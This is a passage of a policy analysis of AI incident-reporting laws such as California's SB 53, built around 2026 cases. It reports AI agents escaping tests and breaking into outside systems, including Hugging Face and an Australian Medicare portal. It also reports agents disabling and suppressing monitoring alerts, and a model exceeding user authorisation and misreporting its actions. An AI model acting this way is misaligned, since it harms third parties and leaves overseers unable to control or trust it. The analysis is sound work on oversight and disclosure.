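On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. The new model was more persistent than its predecessor, but in internal tests it sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes misreported what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

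Press accounts of the decision don't mention an earlier private report to a government. OpenAI may have made one, since it was in regular contact with officials by then, but it gave the failed internal tests as its reason for the decision.

OpenAI also faced other pressures that month. It had paused work on its most capable models a few days earlier, although GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model in the 20 September incident. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, pointed out that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI would have had a reason to look cautious before discussing safety at the White House, but the failed safety test is enough to explain the delay.

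### Why these cases can't isolate the effect of confidentiality

| Decision in 2026 | What officials had heard privately | What the public knew | Government action | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn, 12 June | A reported jailbreak, apparently not from Anthropic | Both models were already on the market | Export-control order | None needed, since the order was binding |
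| GPT-5.6 released to a small group, 26 June | OpenAI's plans and the models' capabilities; details unknown | Press reports of the request, just before the launch | A request, with export controls as a possible threat | OpenAI's own caution |
| Training paused after the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI's findings; details unknown | Hugging Face's announcement | No reported demand | The need to secure test systems; bad publicity |
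| GPT-6 Astra held back, 7 August | OpenAI's plan to delay; timing unclear | OpenAI's finding, announced with the delay | No reported demand | OpenAI's own framework; the July breach |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, 28 September | Nothing reported | Earlier incidents, but not the test results | No reported demand | Failed internal tests; September's incidents; the White House meeting |

Measuring the effect of confidentiality would require comparing two similar developers with the same dangerous finding, one that reported it privately and one that reported it publicly. None of these cases comes close to that. The best pair is GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI held back over cyber capabilities within about six weeks of each other. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 for 13 days after a private briefing and delayed Astra for several weeks after a public announcement. Publicity may have made OpenAI more cautious,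 but Astra was also considerably more dangerous by OpenAI's own measure, and the Hugging Face breach happened in between.

OpenAI also announced its conclusion about Astra within a day of reaching it, so the effects of private and public disclosure can't be separated. In the GPT-5.6 case, the information stayed private longer, but OpenAI held back the launch at the request of officials it had reason to fear refusing. It might have launched as planned if it had briefed a regulator without that leverage.

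Outsiders also hear only about the private disclosures that somebody makes public. If a developer told officials about a danger and launched anyway, or quietly cancelled a model after a confidential warning, nobody else may ever find out. It is hard to guess whether these missing cases would make private reporting look better or worse. California's quarterly summaries could be relevant to all the internal decisions described here, but their contents are secret, so outsiders can't use them to settle the question.

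Officials acted on GPT-5.6 after a private briefing, so such briefings can lead to restrictions. Developers also sometimes slow down without a government order, as OpenAI did with both Astra models. The GPT-5.6 and Fable cases are most consistent with the view that results depend on the government's leverage, but two cases in one month are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Delaying release while internal use continues

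Officials asked OpenAI to limit customer access to GPT-5.6. A company can comply with such a request and still use the model for its own research. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues that this may increase the most serious risks.

The essay describes a company that uses an AI system to build a more capable one, then uses that one to build the next. If an early system has goals that its developers didn't intend, or serves only a few people at the company, it can pass those goals or loyalties on to its successors. Safety tests may come too late if they happen only when the company is considering releasing a system capable of taking over. The system might behave well during testing, or competitive pressure might lead the company to release it anyway. Safety efforts should therefore focus on when the company first lets the AI do its research.

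The essay argues that if a company holds back only the public version of a model, outsiders understand less about what the best models can do, so society has less time to react. A few people inside the company also have capabilities that nobody else has, and independent safety researchers have to study weaker models. The essay tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Its main example is Mythos, which Anthropic had used internally since 24 February and had not released to the general public four months later.

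One objection to public release is that it gives dangerous capabilities to criminals as well as researchers. According to the essay, a delay probably reduces this risk in the short term, but its effect in later years is less certain because sudden jumps in public capabilities could leave defenders unprepared. Rivals can also use a released model to speed up their own AI research, which the essay describes as perhaps the biggest drawback of release. A government that can restrict releases today may also find it easier to restrict internal use later.

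One possible compromise is to give the model to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The essay expects such limited access to miss most of the benefits of a public release. That seems too pessimistic when the main aim is to fix software before attackers find the flaws, because a few large technology companies can do much of that work. The essay's claim is more convincing for public understanding, which limited access does little to improve.

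The Hugging Face breach supports part of the essay's premise, because the harm came from internal testing and two of the models involved were unavailable to the public. Better isolation and monitoring, which are controls on internal use, would have prevented the attack, but releasing those two models earlier would not obviously have done so.

Developers can avoid the problem by slowing both internal use and public release. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, when it paused internal work and delayed the release. Anthropic followed in the autumn. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. Anthropic had also limited its own use of a model while it tested the model and improved its monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier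 model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to the release, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says Anthropic postponed early training of its next model from November to January. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also describes a training delay. Delaying training addresses the essay's concern more directly, because it postpones the more capable model itself. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

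Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, access to its models similar to an employee's. This partly addresses the problem of outsiders' ignorance raised in the essay, since a few independent people can study a model before the company releases it. But thousands of users would find problems that these evaluators miss, and the public learns only what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

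The objection matters more the longer the delay lasts. The White House request kept GPT-5.6 from the general public for 13 days, which probably made little difference to what outsiders understood about AI. Months of internal use are more worrying, particularly if officials know about the model only from a confidential report and have asked the company for nothing but a later launch.

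## How reporting rules affect accuracy

A report can contain nothing false and still leave the regulator with little idea of the danger. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and spends four days in another company's network before anyone notices. The developer could tell California's Office of Emergency Services that on 3 May a model under internal evaluation gained unauthorised access to a third party's systems, and that the access has ended. If the developer also explained why the event counted as a critical safety incident, the report would contain everything SB 53 requires. An official reading it wouldn't learn how long the agent was in the network, who noticed it, or whether it could happen again.

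Often the regulator won't get even that much, because the event may fall outside the legal definition, or the developer may have run no test or one that was unlikely to find the problem.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The Hugging Face breach is a useful test of these definitions because, according to Pho, the state said it fell below the reporting threshold.

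| Kind of incident | What the definition requires | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, access to or tampering with a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury as a result | No known theft of such weights and no known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | On the natural reading, more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident | The right type of event (a cyberattack without human oversight), but no known damage on that scale |
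| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury as a result | OpenAI lost control, but there is no known injury |
| Deception of the developer | A model uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt. OpenAI's models got around its controls, but escaping through a software flaw isn't obviously deception. The exemption for evaluations might not apply, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation it was running to measure hacking, not deception. Someone would also have to decide whether the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI concluded that it "seems far from clear" whether the law required a report. New York and Illinois define the term identically, so their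 laws have the same problem.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. This description omits the law's deception category, which may be the most relevant to what developers are now finding. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this deceptively, and outside a test designed to provoke it, their behaviour would fit the definition better than the Hugging Face breach does. The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed an incident report about this behaviour.

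The developer is also the first to judge whether an event qualifies. If it decides that the event doesn't, it sends the Office nothing to review. From the outside, a company that has wrongly but sincerely dismissed five incidents looks the same as one that has had none.

Newsom's September order asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The November recommendations include expanded incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). But if developers had to report every time an agent did something it wasn't supposed to, a small office could miss the alarming cases among the many trivial ones. Ziosi lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. One solution would be to require a one-line notice of any escape onto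 an outside network, and a full report only if officials ask for it.

### How legislators narrowed the rules in 2025

Earlier drafts of SB 53 defined a critical safety incident more broadly. Amendments listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then limited some categories to actual harm. Some of the older wording may remain in the final act's chapter on whistleblowers, which has its own definition that still includes thefts of model weights that damage only property. So an employee may be responsible for managing a kind of incident that the company doesn't have to report.

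To cover incidents like the Hugging Face breach, legislators would have to add property damage to the loss-of-control category. Restoring it only to the reporting rule for stolen weights would not have covered the breach, because no frontier model's weights are known to have been involved.

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and bans large developers from making them about compliance with their own frameworks. The late amendments also weakened these bans by exempting statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable under the circumstances.

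There is a good argument for this exception. Evaluators often don't know why a model behaved as it did, and OpenAI revised its explanation of the July breach two months later. If every mistake could lead to a penalty, lawyers would remove anything definite from the reports. But the exception means a case is likely to depend on what staff knew and believed when they wrote the statement, and most of the evidence about that is inside the company.

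Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In an earlier draft, fines started at $10,000 and depended on how severe the violation was and whether the company had knowingly created the risk, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California pushes AI regulation as experts reveal looming dangers*. Under Kaplow and Shavell's model, if the state discovers one hidden incident in five, the largest fine now adds $200,000 to the expected cost of hiding one, down from $2 million. Even $2 million might not have influenced a company deciding on a major launch.

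SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but it penalizes only large developers for failing to do so.

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

In August 2026, after the breach, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents". According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI meant conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal controls.

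This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, and it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The duty to monitor is also valuable because a developer can report only what it has discovered. But the passage Engadget quotes covers monitoring and doesn't mention reporting. Unless legislators also changed the reporting definition, a developer could presumably comply by detecting an incident without reporting it. The proposed definition also concerns harm to third parties, so an agent that switched off its own developer's monitors wouldn't count.

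### What a summary leaves out

California officials see only a developer's summary of internal-use assessments that it designed itself, and a truthful summary can hide a lot.

A developer could truthfully report that "the model did not escape in our tests" after 20 attempts or after 300, but 20 attempts without an escape are weak evidence of safety. A model that escapes 14% of the time would still produce that result about 5% of the time, since 0.86^20 ≈ 0.05. By the same standard, 300 attempts without an escape would rule out any escape rate above about 1%.

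A developer can also choose which test to describe. Suppose it runs five versions of a test, with ten attempts each, on a model that escapes 10% of the time. Each version has a 35% chance of showing no escapes, so the developer has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.65^5) of getting at least one such reassuring result to report. Describing only that version would probably be misleading enough to break SB 53's false-statement rule, but an official who doesn't know about the other four would have no reason to suspect anything.

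The choice of task affects how a model appears, even when nobody is trying to mislead. OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra different tasks and got opposite impressions of it. A regulator with only OpenAI's summary would have viewed the model much more favourably.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies unverified company reporting as a general weakness of the rules on internal use. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both call for confidential risk summaries instead of the underlying evaluation data, and neither provides an independent way to verify them. Officials can't reliably determine independently which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them.

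Kwon and Casper add that companies can retrain and reconnect internal models continuously, because no customer depends on a stable version. SB 53 doesn't define which changes require an updated summary between quarterly reports. A summary could therefore be badly out of date by the time an official reads it. Internal versions also often lack the training that makes public models refuse dangerous requests, so results from the public version may not apply to them.

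Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions," whereas managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. That seems slightly harsh, because developers must also disclose results, but it describes their frameworks fairly.

Developers would find it much harder to write misleading summaries if the state required them to include a few details: the number of attempts, whether safeguards were on, every version of the test they ran, and the result they had decided in advance to treat as dangerous. These details would fit on a page and usually would not reveal trade secrets.

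### Four ways to manage information about risk

Ezell and Bucknall studied how tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical companies handled evidence of harm, and identified four types of practices that AI developers might copy. The AI examples below illustrate these types and are not findings about any company.

*Information generation* means influencing what research people do and how they do it. A developer might test thoroughly for hacking ability but never check whether a model will sabotage its own monitoring. The developer can then truthfully report that it has no evidence of sabotage.

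*Information visibility* means controlling who sees the results, inside and outside the company. Tobacco companies did this when they stayed silent about lung cancer. An AI developer might let its safety team see an alarming result but leave it out of its report to the regulator.

A company can also shape the *perceived credibility* of evidence, meaning how much others trust it and how they interpret it. It might blame an escape on a badly built test environment, or criticise an outside study for using too few trials. Such objections are sometimes correct, as the Government Accountability Office conceded about its own tests. A regulator therefore can't treat them as a sign of bad faith, and will need the data to decide who is right.

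Finally, *information acknowledgment* is whether the company admits, even internally, that a risk exists. Managers might tell staff to record an escape as a "configuration issue", so that no document shows that anyone recognised a reportable incident. If the state later asked, the company could say it had never discovered one.

SB 53's rule on false statements mainly addresses companies that hide what they know from regulators or explain it misleadingly. It does much less to get companies to produce information in the first place, because a company that hasn't run a test has no results to misstate.

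### What outsiders can infer from silence

A developer's silence can be informative. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why in 1981, using the reasoning that Prescott later applied to bank ratings. Their argument depends on everyone knowing that a seller has evidence about its product and can prove what the evidence shows.

The argument fails if outsiders don't know whether the evidence exists, a case Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. A silent company might have a bad result or no result at all, so outsiders give it some benefit of the doubt. Companies with bad results can therefore stay silent and look the same as those that haven't tested.

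A simple version shows how large the effect is. Suppose a test gives every model a danger score from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and a share *q* of developers have run the test. Developers want to look safe. They can stay silent but can't fake a score. Those that haven't tested stay silent because they have nothing to publish, and outsiders judge every silent developer by the average danger of the whole silent group. Let *t* be that average. A developer that has tested will publish any score below *t* and hide any score above it. On a scale from 0 to 1, this gives

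*t* = (1 − √(1 − *q*)) / *q*.

| Share of developers that have tested | Scores they hide | Share of tested developers that hide their score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Above 59 | 41% |
| 75% | Above 67 | 33% |
| 96% | Above 83 | 17% |
| 100% | None | 0% |

When 75% of developers have tested their models, for example, half of the models without published scores are untested and would score 50 on average. The other half were tested and scored above 67, with an average of about 83. The average for the whole group is 67, so no developer with a higher, more dangerous score gains by publishing it. Even when 96% of developers have tested, the scores of the most dangerous sixth of tested models stay unpublished.

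The leading companies routinely publish the results of their tests for cyber and biological capabilities, so if one of them released a new model without mentioning biological risk, people would ask why. Outsiders know much less about which internal models exist and which forms of misbehaviour a company checks for, so leaving these out does the company very little harm.

SB 53's published frameworks could help make confidential reports more accurate. If a company's framework commits it to a specific test before extensive internal use, outsiders know that the result should exist. They can't know this if the framework only promises to assess risks "as appropriate". Officials who receive the confidential summaries could also compare them with the framework and ask about missing tests, although SB 53 doesn't expressly require the developer to answer.

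### When compulsory disclosure discourages testing

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that compulsory disclosure can reduce the amount of evidence, even if testing is free. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested and is hiding the result, so sellers do best to test and publish. When the law forces every seller who has tested to publish, buyers can infer that a silent seller hasn't tested. They then assume average quality, and a seller may prefer that to testing and risking a bad result.

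A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell later considered information that costs money to acquire. Suppose a safety test costs a developer 5, and good and bad results are equally likely. The developer gains 20 from publishing a good result and loses 20 from publishing a bad one. If it must publish any result, these gains and losses average to zero and it loses the 5 it spent on the test, so it doesn't test. If it may hide a bad result, it gains 10 on average before paying for the test, so it tests. Customers might trust silent developers less, but that would also hurt developers that hadn't tested, which would make testing more attractive.

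When disclosure is voluntary, the developer hides the bad results, which are half of the total, from customers. But the developer still knows about the danger and might do something about it. When disclosure is compulsory but testing is not, the developer does not test, so neither it nor its customers learn of the danger.

The theory probably fits some AI tests better than others. Developers will measure hacking ability regardless of the disclosure rule, because the same skill makes a model better at programming, which customers pay for. Tests of whether a model deceives its developer have less commercial value, so developers are more tempted to skip them.

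California requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and to follow what they have written, so they can't just stop testing. But each developer writes its own framework, and can promise an easy test, or 20 attempts instead of 300. The duty to disclose may therefore affect the quality of tests more than their number, and a summary is a poor way to detect a drop in quality.

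Ezell and Bucknall's policy options include mandating experimentation, which would prevent companies from choosing not to test. They also include expanding legal privileges, which could presumably let a company investigate itself without disclosing every finding to its opponents in court. This would encourage testing, but it partly conflicts with another of their options, limiting confidentiality protections. A government would have to decide whether it is more worried about companies failing to test or concealing what they find.

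### False-statement rules and whistleblowers

SB 53's ban on misleading statements isn't limited to public ones, so it should cover confidential summaries. Misleading statements are much easier to catch in public, where a company's employees, customers and rivals can compare its claims about a model with what they know. A confidential summary has only a few readers, and none of them has the raw data. Only the Attorney General can sue over a false summary, and the act doesn't expressly provide for him to receive the summaries.

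According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

Whistleblowers are the most promising source of information about internal models, because they may have seen the full results. SB 53 protects an eligible employee who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. In court, the employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the company's retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the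 same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the whistleblower monthly updates, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the test servers and notices an escape may not qualify, and legislators removed contractors from coverage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

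California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. But SB 53 defines incidents narrowly, so if an escape falls below the reporting threshold, keeping quiet about it may not violate the act. The engineer might then be alarmed by the escape but have no violation to report. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to Kwon and Casper.

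### Independent audits

An auditor could check a report without waiting for someone to come forward. Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California dropped a similar requirement from SB 53, but Governor Newsom has since signed two laws that prepare for one. Random Lengths News reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems for safety, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

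By that description, the two California laws create a supply of qualified auditors but don't make developers use them, as the November recommendations would.

How much an audit improves accuracy depends on what the auditor may examine. An auditor who only compares the developer's summary with its framework would approve the clean test in the earlier example. One who could read the complete test logs would find the four tests that went badly, and one who could rerun the tests with more attempts might discover dangers the developer had missed. An auditor whose next contract depends on the developer also has a reason to be lenient. California's registry might reduce this problem, but having the state choose the auditor would be safer.

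### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Outside investigators have uncovered incidents that reporting rules missed. OpenAI and other companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. A coalition of 15 states has demanded information from OpenAI about a breach, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

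California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and sued it on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

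OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports, and would continue to share information with the Attorney General.

The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Bonta may have left out SB 53 because the state had already said that the breach fell below its reporting threshold, and because a false-statement claim would be subject to its good-faith exception and $1 million cap. He may also have chosen the older laws because they let him ask for a court order making OpenAI test its models safely. The most prominent case so far about whether a developer told the truth about its safety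 therefore relies on laws that California didn't write for AI.

The state also claims that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the state got a number from an investigation that it probably would not have gotten from reports under SB 53. Most of these events presumably hurt nobody, and some may have been trivial, so few would have met the definition of a critical safety incident. It isn't clear how OpenAI or the state decided which events to count.

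According to the complaint, even the subpoenas brought little detail. OpenAI allegedly answered with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages describing some incidents in general terms. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports Bonta's claim that the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions. If the state can't get full answers with a subpoena, it is unlikely to get them from a form that asks for a "short and plain statement".

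Supporters of confidential reporting could instead argue that a company expecting a lawsuit has good reason to tell investigators as little as possible, and might have told a discreet safety agency more. OpenAI's public conduct gives this some support. In September it published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", a much lower threshold than SB 53's. But OpenAI decides how to apply that framework, and Bonta's allegations, if true, suggest that it would be unwise to rely on the company's own count of incidents.

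## How reporting rules affect timing

Even an accurate report can't influence a launch that has already happened. Four delays can separate a dangerous event from its public disclosure: the time the developer takes to notice the event, the time it takes to tell an authority, the time officials take to act, and the time until someone publishes, which may never happen.

The reporting laws mostly limit the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but sets no deadline for discovery. The Office of Emergency Services must review each report but has no deadline for finishing. The public has to wait for the anonymised annual report, so an incident from January might not appear in any form until the following year.

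### The deadlines

The California rows of this table follow the California Legislature, and the others follow Kodama and Chen.

| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| | Critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovering the risk |
| | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
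| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | Death of a person | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| | Updates on an unresolved incident | At least every four weeks |
| | Final report | Within 60 days of resolution |

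The European deadlines are shortest for events whose harm may still be spreading. A developer has two days to report a disrupted power grid and ten days to report a death, presumably because a quick warning can still limit the damage to the grid.

California's 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so a developer doesn't have to send an urgent warning until harm has occurred, except in cases of deception by a model.

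Regulators learn about dangerous test results later than they learn about incidents. If a company sends its internal-use summaries on the last day of each quarter and finishes an assessment on 2 January, the Office receives the result 88 days later. For assessments finished at random times, the average delay would be about six weeks. The California Legislature also mentions "written updates, as appropriate", but doesn't explain when a company should send one. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 lasted only 13 days, so a quarterly summary could easily arrive too late for officials who might want to influence a release.

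### Why a clock that starts at discovery has little effect on monitoring

SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". An engineer might see strange network traffic on a Monday, a security team might trace it to an escaped agent on Wednesday, and lawyers might decide three weeks later that the escape meets the legal definition. A company could argue that it discovered the incident only when its lawyers made that decision.

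The table uses that lenient reading for three imaginary developers that each have a reportable incident on day 0.

| Developer | Sees the evidence | Decides that the event qualifies | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors continuously and decides quickly | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 16 |
| Monitors continuously and decides slowly | Day 0 | Day 40 | Day 55 |
| Reviews its logs every three months and decides quickly | Day 90 | Day 91 | Day 106 |

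All three developers can comply with the law. The most careful one gets no credit for its speed and has to report first, when it knows least about what happened. A court might instead count the deadline from when the evidence first appears, which would require the second developer to report by day 15, but the third would still have until day 105.

OpenAI spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for past misbehaviour by its models, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Companies have reasons to pay for this monitoring, such as stopping an attack before it does more damage, but the reporting deadline isn't one of them. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to three wouldn't change that, and might make staff slower to call something an incident.

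Legislators could address slow decisions by counting the reporting deadline from when any employee first flags the event. Slow monitoring is harder to address. If the deadline ran from the event itself, a company that searched its old logs would find incidents that were already overdue, and reporting them would mean admitting it had broken the law. That would discourage reviews like OpenAI's current one, which covers tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A separate duty to monitor, like the one OpenAI proposed for California, avoids this problem.

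### The Medicare breach

The best-documented example of these delays comes from Australia. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When the agent couldn't get the figures it was looking for, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, didn't notice the break-in.

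In November the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The timeline below is in Australian time and relies mainly on Information Age's account of those documents in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5am | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
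| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the vulnerability is real | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm it | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have heard | 92 |
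| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June rather than 19 June. Both dates are right, because early morning on 19 June in Canberra was still 18 June in the United States.

The date of discovery is less certain. OpenAI says it identified the activity in mid-August, which roughly fits the internal record. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* gives mid-August in one paragraph and July in another. The July date may come from confusing the incident with the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the review that found the Medicare breach. OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face breach around 20 July, so its review is unlikely to have found the Medicare breach before then. OpenAI therefore took at least 29 days, and at most about 52, to tell Australia.

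If the 12 August date is used, OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and 29 more to report it, and the government took another 14 to tell the public. A deadline that runs from discovery would not have started until more than half of those 97 days had passed. A 72-hour limit would have moved OpenAI's emailed report from day 83 to day 57, and a 15-day limit would have moved it to day 69.

Faster detection could have saved more time. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company now monitors models in training in real time, and that this had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is OpenAI's own account of one incident, but two days is much shorter than 83.

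### What OpenAI and the government each did with the time

OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Meanwhile, the portal still had the vulnerability the agent had used, and someone else could have found it. Services Australia didn't need a full explanation of the agent's behaviour to start fixing it.

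On 1 September, after OpenAI's staff had recorded the Medicare breach but before they reported it, the company confirmed that another model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached its Critical level and said it would release the model soon. An official considering whether OpenAI could control its agents would have wanted to know about the breach. It isn't clear whether any government knew.

The Australian government was responsible for the 14-day delay after the email, although OpenAI made a quick response less likely. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody saw the message for 35 and a half hours. The email said that an OpenAI model had found a "security vulnerability" and used it to read internal files. A busy analyst might well have treated this as an ordinary bug report. Kwon said staff had contacted technical people because they thought of the breach as a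 technical matter.

Services Australia then waited until after the weekend to begin validating the report. Senior officials didn't yet know about the breach, but this didn't necessarily delay the technical work, because the agency started repairs while the investigation continued. It did mean that the people who could question OpenAI about its other models were left out of the discussion for nine days. The emails also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

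Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government and objected to how it did so. He promised to investigate why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government's failure to detect the breach is at least as worrying as OpenAI's delay in reporting it. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

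Services Australia has itself often reported breaches late. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25 it notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches, 117 of them 50 or more days after learning of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. A 2023 internal audit also found that the agency wasn't finishing its breach assessments within the 30 days allowed by law. Unlike the OpenAI breach, most of these cases involved fraudsters tricking customers out of personal details, but they suggest that a statutory deadline has little effect unless someone enforces it.

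### Did any law require OpenAI to report?

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the incident in Australia, though none of the public accounts settles the question. Australia has no mandatory reporting regime for AI incidents. Its data-breach scheme mainly concerns personal information, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, but that prohibition does not create a duty to report them. A government taskforce is examining whether OpenAI broke the law.

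The US state laws didn't fit the case any better. The breach probably wasn't a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, because it hurt nobody and the agent apparently didn't deceive OpenAI when it got around the portal's barriers. Even if it had been one, SB 53 doesn't mention passing reports to a foreign government. New York's law hadn't taken effect yet.

Europe's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches looks more promising, but it may not cover unreleased models. Kodama and Chen quote the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In this case, OpenAI was testing an experimental internal model on a foreign government's website. The exclusion could also affect other cases, since many of the incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models.

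The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it. According to Information Age, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said Australia would hear of any misbehaviour by the company's AI within days, even without such a law. He said Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no case like OpenAI's.

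### Incidents that became public months later

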